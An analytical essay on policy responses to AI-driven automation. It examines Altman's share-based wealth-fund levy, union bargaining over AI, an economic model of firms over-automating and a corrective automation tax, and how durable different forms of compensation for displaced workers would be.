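OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as a starting point for discussion. The company offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses. A blog commentary, *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, objects that a company with $25 billion in annualised revenue committed no new capital. A critic who had worked in the US Senate told Fortune (*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence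 is so big*, 2026) that senators had heard the same ideas in 2023 and 2024, and that the missing piece was a way to carry them out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described at least one of the ideas, a wealth fund, five years before the paper.

### A levy payable in shares

Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Every year, companies above a certain valuation would pay the fund 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of their land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute cash and shares to all adults each year.

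Altman valued US companies at $50 trillion and private land at $30 trillion, assumed both would double in ten years, and subtracted 15 per cent because the tax would lower their prices, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5 per cent levy would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. Land provides three-eighths of this, so the levy on company shares alone would pay each adult about $8,500.

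A company could pay by issuing new shares, which would use no cash but would reduce existing owners' stakes. If the public kept all the shares it received, it would own 22 per cent of each company after ten years and 40 per cent after twenty.

Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. At a seminar recorded in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the tax economist William Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner but worried about avoidance. If a government taxes only some kinds of wealth, people can move their money into others, such as gold, art or yachts. Altman also conceded in his essay that companies would have a reason to stay private, or to pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it. At the seminar, he described his own economic and policy predictions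 as "probably bad".

A simpler version, giving Americans equity in AI companies, came up in Washington in 2026. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump would meet AI companies to discuss the idea, though no legal mechanism for it existed. In July, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) described early talks on a public ownership deal. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent as well, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal) reported that OpenAI would donate between 1 and 5 per cent, so the fund would need no taxpayers' money.

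At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 per cent of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion, or $170 for each of 250 million adults. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year, each adult would get less than $7 a year. Gifts from other companies would raise that sum, and the shares could multiply in value. But a single gift of 5 per cent equals only about two years of Altman's levy and would do little for someone who had lost a job.

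### What workers can negotiate

The Irish union Fórsa objects that workers barely figure in OpenAI's plan. Callinan, writing for the union in *Big Tech is writing a New Deal, so where is our government?*, finds the word "union" only once, in a passage on trials of a 32-hour week. Callinan thinks many of the proposals deserve serious attention but distrusts the order of priorities, because a wealth fund is much harder to legislate than safety standards and OpenAI can keep working unconstrained while politicians argue about it. Callinan also objects that citizens would receive benefits designed by someone else, whereas workers in the 1930s won theirs by organising.

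OpenAI's paper offers a partial answer. As quoted in *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, it calls for a formal way for workers to collaborate with management so that AI improves job quality. But an employer can listen to its workers and then do what it had already planned. Callinan gives the example of the Irish health service, which consulted more than 30 organisations on its AI strategy, none of which represented workers.

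Most forums where unions, employers and officials could negotiate over AI cannot bind anyone. Ireland's National Economic and Social Council can only advise the government on AI. Participants at the 2025 AGI Social Contract Summit discussed how to share wealth in an economy where AI could do most work, but the summit had no authority over governments or companies. Sweden's Labor Market AI Council is also a forum for discussion. Swedish law requires an employer to negotiate with its union before making major changes at work, but the employer may go ahead if they cannot agree. A union that wants a firm rule therefore has to get it into a collective agreement.

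Singapore comes closest to binding employers. Its government negotiates regularly with the national union federation and the employers' federation, and together they issue voluntary wage guidelines each year. The government can enforce other agreed rules by making them a condition of something employers need. Since 2022, for example, firms that want to hire foreign workers have had to pay their local workers certain minimum wages. The government could use the same method to require retraining before layoffs.

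In Hollywood, unions have negotiated binding terms on AI directly with employers. Screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118. Under the writers' contract, studios may not treat AI output as a writer's work in order to reduce someone's credit or pay. They also may not require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they provide was generated by AI. The actors' contract requires consent and payment for a digital replica of a performer. When a replica made during a production does work the actor would otherwise have done, the studio owes the actor's normal pay for those days, so it can save on sets and scheduling but not on the actor's pay. For five days' work by the replica of an actor who earns $1,000 a day, the studio owes $5,000.

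The terms are weaker for a synthetic performer that does not resemble any real actor. The studio has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but doesn't need its permission. The writers' contract also left open whether studios may train AI on scripts. Both contracts ran for about three years, so the unions had to bargain over AI again in 2026, when the studios had much better tools. A short contract lets a union respond to technology it could not foresee, but it also gives employers a regular opportunity to take terms back.

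### Why firms may automate too much

Employers might also prefer slower automation if they could all agree on it. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, workers who lose their jobs buy less, and every firm in the industry loses sales as a result. The symbols here are new:

- *N* is the number of firms, and α is the fraction of its tasks that a firm gives to AI.
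- *s* is the saving per task, meaning the worker's wage *w* less the cost of the AI.
- λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on the industry's products.
- η is the fraction of lost wages that displaced workers recover from new jobs or benefits.
- *k* measures how quickly automation becomes harder. Fitting AI into the next task costs *k*α.

Each automated task reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1−η)*w*. The firms share those sales equally, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/*N* of the loss. Acting alone, it automates until

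α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*,

whereas all the firms together would earn most at

α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

Suppose the wage is 100, AI costs 30, displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their wages, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and *k* is 100. Automating a task then saves the firm 70 and reduces the industry's sales by 35. The table compares the results with a baseline of no automation.

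| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per original job | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6 | 36.8% |
| 7 | 65% | 1.6 | 45.5% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 49% |

A single firm bears the whole loss of sales, so it automates as much as several firms would if they decided together. With very many competitors, firms automate twice as much and gain nothing from it, while workers lose about twice as much income.

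If seven firms agreed to automate only 35 per cent, each would gain 6.1. A firm that broke the agreement and automated 65 per cent would gain 10.6, leaving the others with 4.6. It would also do better by automating 65 per cent if the others did, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among firms is self-enforcing. An agreement among only some of the firms achieves less. Four of the seven would settle on 50 per cent, and the three outsiders would stay at 65.

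The conclusion is too strong if firms face the same choice every year. Under the condition for keeping a pact, a firm stays in if its discount factor is at least (10.6 − 6.1)/(10.6 − 1.6), or 0.5, provided the others notice a breach after a year and then stop limiting their own automation. If they take two years to notice, the discount factor must be at least 0.71. Many firms are that patient. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that rivals cannot observe how much a firm automates, that firms can rarely reverse such investments, and that breaches are harder to detect when there are many firms. These are good reasons to expect a pact to fail in customer support, where thousands of employers are automating at once. A pact might be more likely to hold among a few large employers whose workers belong to the same union, because the union would see which jobs had gone. The employers would still have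 to convince competition authorities that the agreement was legal.

### The automation tax and its assumptions

The remedy in *The AI Layoff Trap* is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes other firms:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*).

With seven firms the tax is 30. Automating a task saves a firm 40 after tax, and each firm automates 35 per cent of its tasks. The government collects 10.5 per original job. If it returns all the revenue to the firms in equal shares, each firm is 6.1 per job better off than without any automation. If it returns nothing, each is 4.4 worse off. The firms need at least 6 of the 10.5 back to do as well as they would without the tax, which leaves up to 4.5 per job for workers. Unions and employers could therefore both gain from such a tax, but they would have to agree on how to divide the revenue.

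Spending the revenue on retraining could lower the tax over time. If displaced workers recovered 60 per cent of their wages instead of 30, the tax would fall to about 17, and the firms' best level of automation would rise to 50 per cent.

At the GovAI seminar, Gale dismissed a tax on robots, asking whether a washing machine or a personal computer would count as a robot. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could measure automation from payroll records, purchases of AI services and compulsory reports. Payroll records show that a job has gone, but not whether AI replaced the worker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax in one country could also push automation abroad.

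Their result depends most on the assumption that displaced workers lose income. If workers replace all their lost income (η = 1), firms automate the right amount, and if workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Displaced workers in earlier layoffs usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, which supports the assumption. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, but this matters less. If owners spent half, seven firms would automate 61 per cent of tasks instead of 65.

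The difficulty of installing AI matters more. If that difficulty, *k*, fell from 100 to 30, the seven firms would automate every task whether they decided separately or together, because the savings would outweigh the lost sales. A tax could no longer raise profits, so the case for slowing automation would rest only on the harm to workers, who would lose 70 per cent of their income.

In another version of the model, AI produces more per task than a person. Each firm then automates still more to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm does the same. Prices also fall, however, so customers get more for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the model as a warning, because layoffs have not yet reached the scale it describes. They suggest looking for mass layoffs alongside falling profits, a combination that ordinary models of cost-saving technology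 would not predict.

A public wealth fund would hardly change how much firms automate in this model. If it held 5 per cent of the seven firms and citizens spent the dividends as workers spend their wages, the firms would automate 64.9 per cent of tasks instead of 65. If it held half, the share Senator Bernie Sanders wants such a fund to hold in AI companies, they would automate 63.6 per cent. A basic income or a tax on profits would not change the figure, since neither affects what a firm gains by automating one more task. These policies can compensate people for automation, but slowing it would require a different policy.

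### What people can demand from those who control AI

People also need enough power to obtain compensation, and AI may reduce that power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between people and AI systems. Much of the model still applies if AI remains a tool and people bargain with those who control it.

Bargaining guarantees each side only its outside option, which is what it would get without a deal, and this can be less than it had before. Suppose most people had a living standard of 100 before AI and would have 60 without a deal with the owners of AI. They should then accept 70, even though they had more before. Their living standard could fall to 60 without violence, because the owners of AI could outbid everyone else for land, energy and materials.

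People have two kinds of leverage in the model. They can supply something the other side needs, and they can impose costs on it if talks fail. Let *v* be the fraction of output that depends on their cooperation, and *h* the fraction they could destroy or block. Let *n* be the share of resources they need to live as well as before. If those who control AI care nothing for others, they will accept an agreement that gives people this much only if

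*n* < *v* + *h*.

If people need 20 per cent of output and their cooperation accounts for 30 per cent, such an agreement is possible, though hard bargaining may still leave them with less than they need. If AI takes over enough work that *v* falls to 10 per cent and *h* to 5 per cent, the agreement is no longer possible. Growth can help by reducing *n*. In an economy so productive that people need only 5 per cent, leverage of 15 per cent is enough. But if people have no leverage, growth gives the owners no reason to share, however small a share people need.

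A group also loses its leverage if the other side can get the same thing from someone else. The Pacific dockworkers prevented this by bargaining as one unit. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls something AI depends on, perhaps chips, stays well off long after everyone else has come to rely on the goodwill of others. Public control of data centres would therefore protect the public only as long as the officials in charge answered to the public.

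Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will come to depend less on people and that people's ability to impose costs will shrink relative to what AI can produce. Governments that answer to voters can still tax companies and close data centres, which keeps *h* high. Mohseni's recommendations include preserving that kind of power.

### The case that human work stays needed

The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the supply of AI is limited. For example, if an hour of computing can produce research worth 100 or prepare four sets of accounts, each set prepared means giving up research worth 25. A firm would therefore pay a person nearly 25 to prepare a set instead, even if the person were slower and worse at accounting.

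The wage depends on computing staying scarce. If the firm builds so many data centres that another hour of computing produces research worth only 8, it will pay no more than 2 for the accounts. Smith also allows for an exception if it becomes profitable to take energy away from people to run more computers.

Altman argued at the GovAI seminar that new kinds of jobs will appear, even if they look silly to us today, because people want connection with others and their desire for status has no limit. Predictions that a new technology would end work have always been wrong. But Altman expected jobs to change more this time than in any earlier technological revolution, and Gale warned that the speed of the change could do harm even if people eventually found other work.

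Mohseni accepts that people may still contribute something but points out that this alone won't keep them as well off as before. Their contribution must be worth more than the share of resources they need, and others must not be able to undercut them. Nurses whom patients prefer to machines may meet both conditions, but accountants who compete with one another for work that machines could also do probably won't. The case for continued human work is therefore stronger for some jobs than for workers in general, and a pact that relied on such work would still need to compensate people whose jobs had lost their value.

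### Promises of money and assets handed over now

Compensation can be a promise of future payments, such as a basic income once AI has replaced enough workers. Such a promise faces Powell's commitment problem, because workers may have lost their bargaining power by the time the payments are due. In Mohseni's version of the problem, people may stop AI development because they expect worse terms later, even though both sides would gain if it continued under a promise they could trust. Mohseni therefore recommends securing commitments while people can still stop development.

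Suppose a company promises people 10 a year, starting now, and they have a discount factor of 0.95. The promise is worth 200 to them if they are certain of the money, but only 69 if they see a 10 per cent chance each year that the payments will end for good. An asset that pays 5.4 a year would be worth just as much to them if they saw only a 3 per cent chance each year of losing it. A company that intends to keep its promise could therefore satisfy them at little more than half the cost by handing over the asset today.

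No form of compensation is entirely safe, however, and each has its own weaknesses.

| Form of compensation | What a later government could do | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cash benefits promised by law | Cut them in a budget | Move taxable profits abroad |
| Annual levy in shares | Stop future transfers | Stay private or move abroad |
| Shares in a public fund | Sell them or redirect the income | Issue cheap shares to others, or move its business to a new company |
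| Shares that individuals own | Tax or confiscate them | The same as with a public fund |
| Terms in a union contract | Change labour law | Refuse to renew them |

Cash benefits are the easiest to undo. A later government could cut a basic income, as Ireland's government cut public pay in 2009. The levy is safer because repealing it would not take back the shares already transferred. Altman wanted a constitutional amendment to fix the range of permitted rates, mainly to stop voters from awarding themselves too much. The amendment would protect recipients only if it also set a minimum rate above zero. Altman would also delay the full rate until the economy had grown by 50 per cent, and by then AI companies might be strong enough to block it.

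A public fund can keep its assets and still cut what it pays people. Alaska's constitution has protected the capital of the state's oil fund since 1976, but it does not guarantee residents' annual dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. Shares in individual accounts are harder for a government to redirect, but people who need money may sell them, leaving ownership as concentrated as before. Altman would bar citizens from selling or borrowing against future distributions, but they could still sell shares they had already received.

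The dockworkers' fund received fixed payments, which fell far behind the employers' savings. Shares in many companies avoid this weakness because their value rises if AI is worth, say, ten times what people expect. But a government that owns a large part of the industry also loses money when it restricts a profitable model for safety reasons. Altman sees an advantage in every citizen wanting share prices to rise, and relies on strong political leadership to protect the environment and human rights from the pressure to raise them.

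A shareholder's rights depend on someone enforcing them. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni cites, hopes that people could live on income from what they own as long as all parties accept the same law. Mohseni objects that if people have lost their leverage, their income depends on whoever enforces that law. If the public held non-voting shares in an AI company and the company moved its best models to a new firm, a court would have to be willing and able to stop the transfer. Voting rights and a ban on such transfers would help, and the public has more power to demand them before it consents than afterwards.
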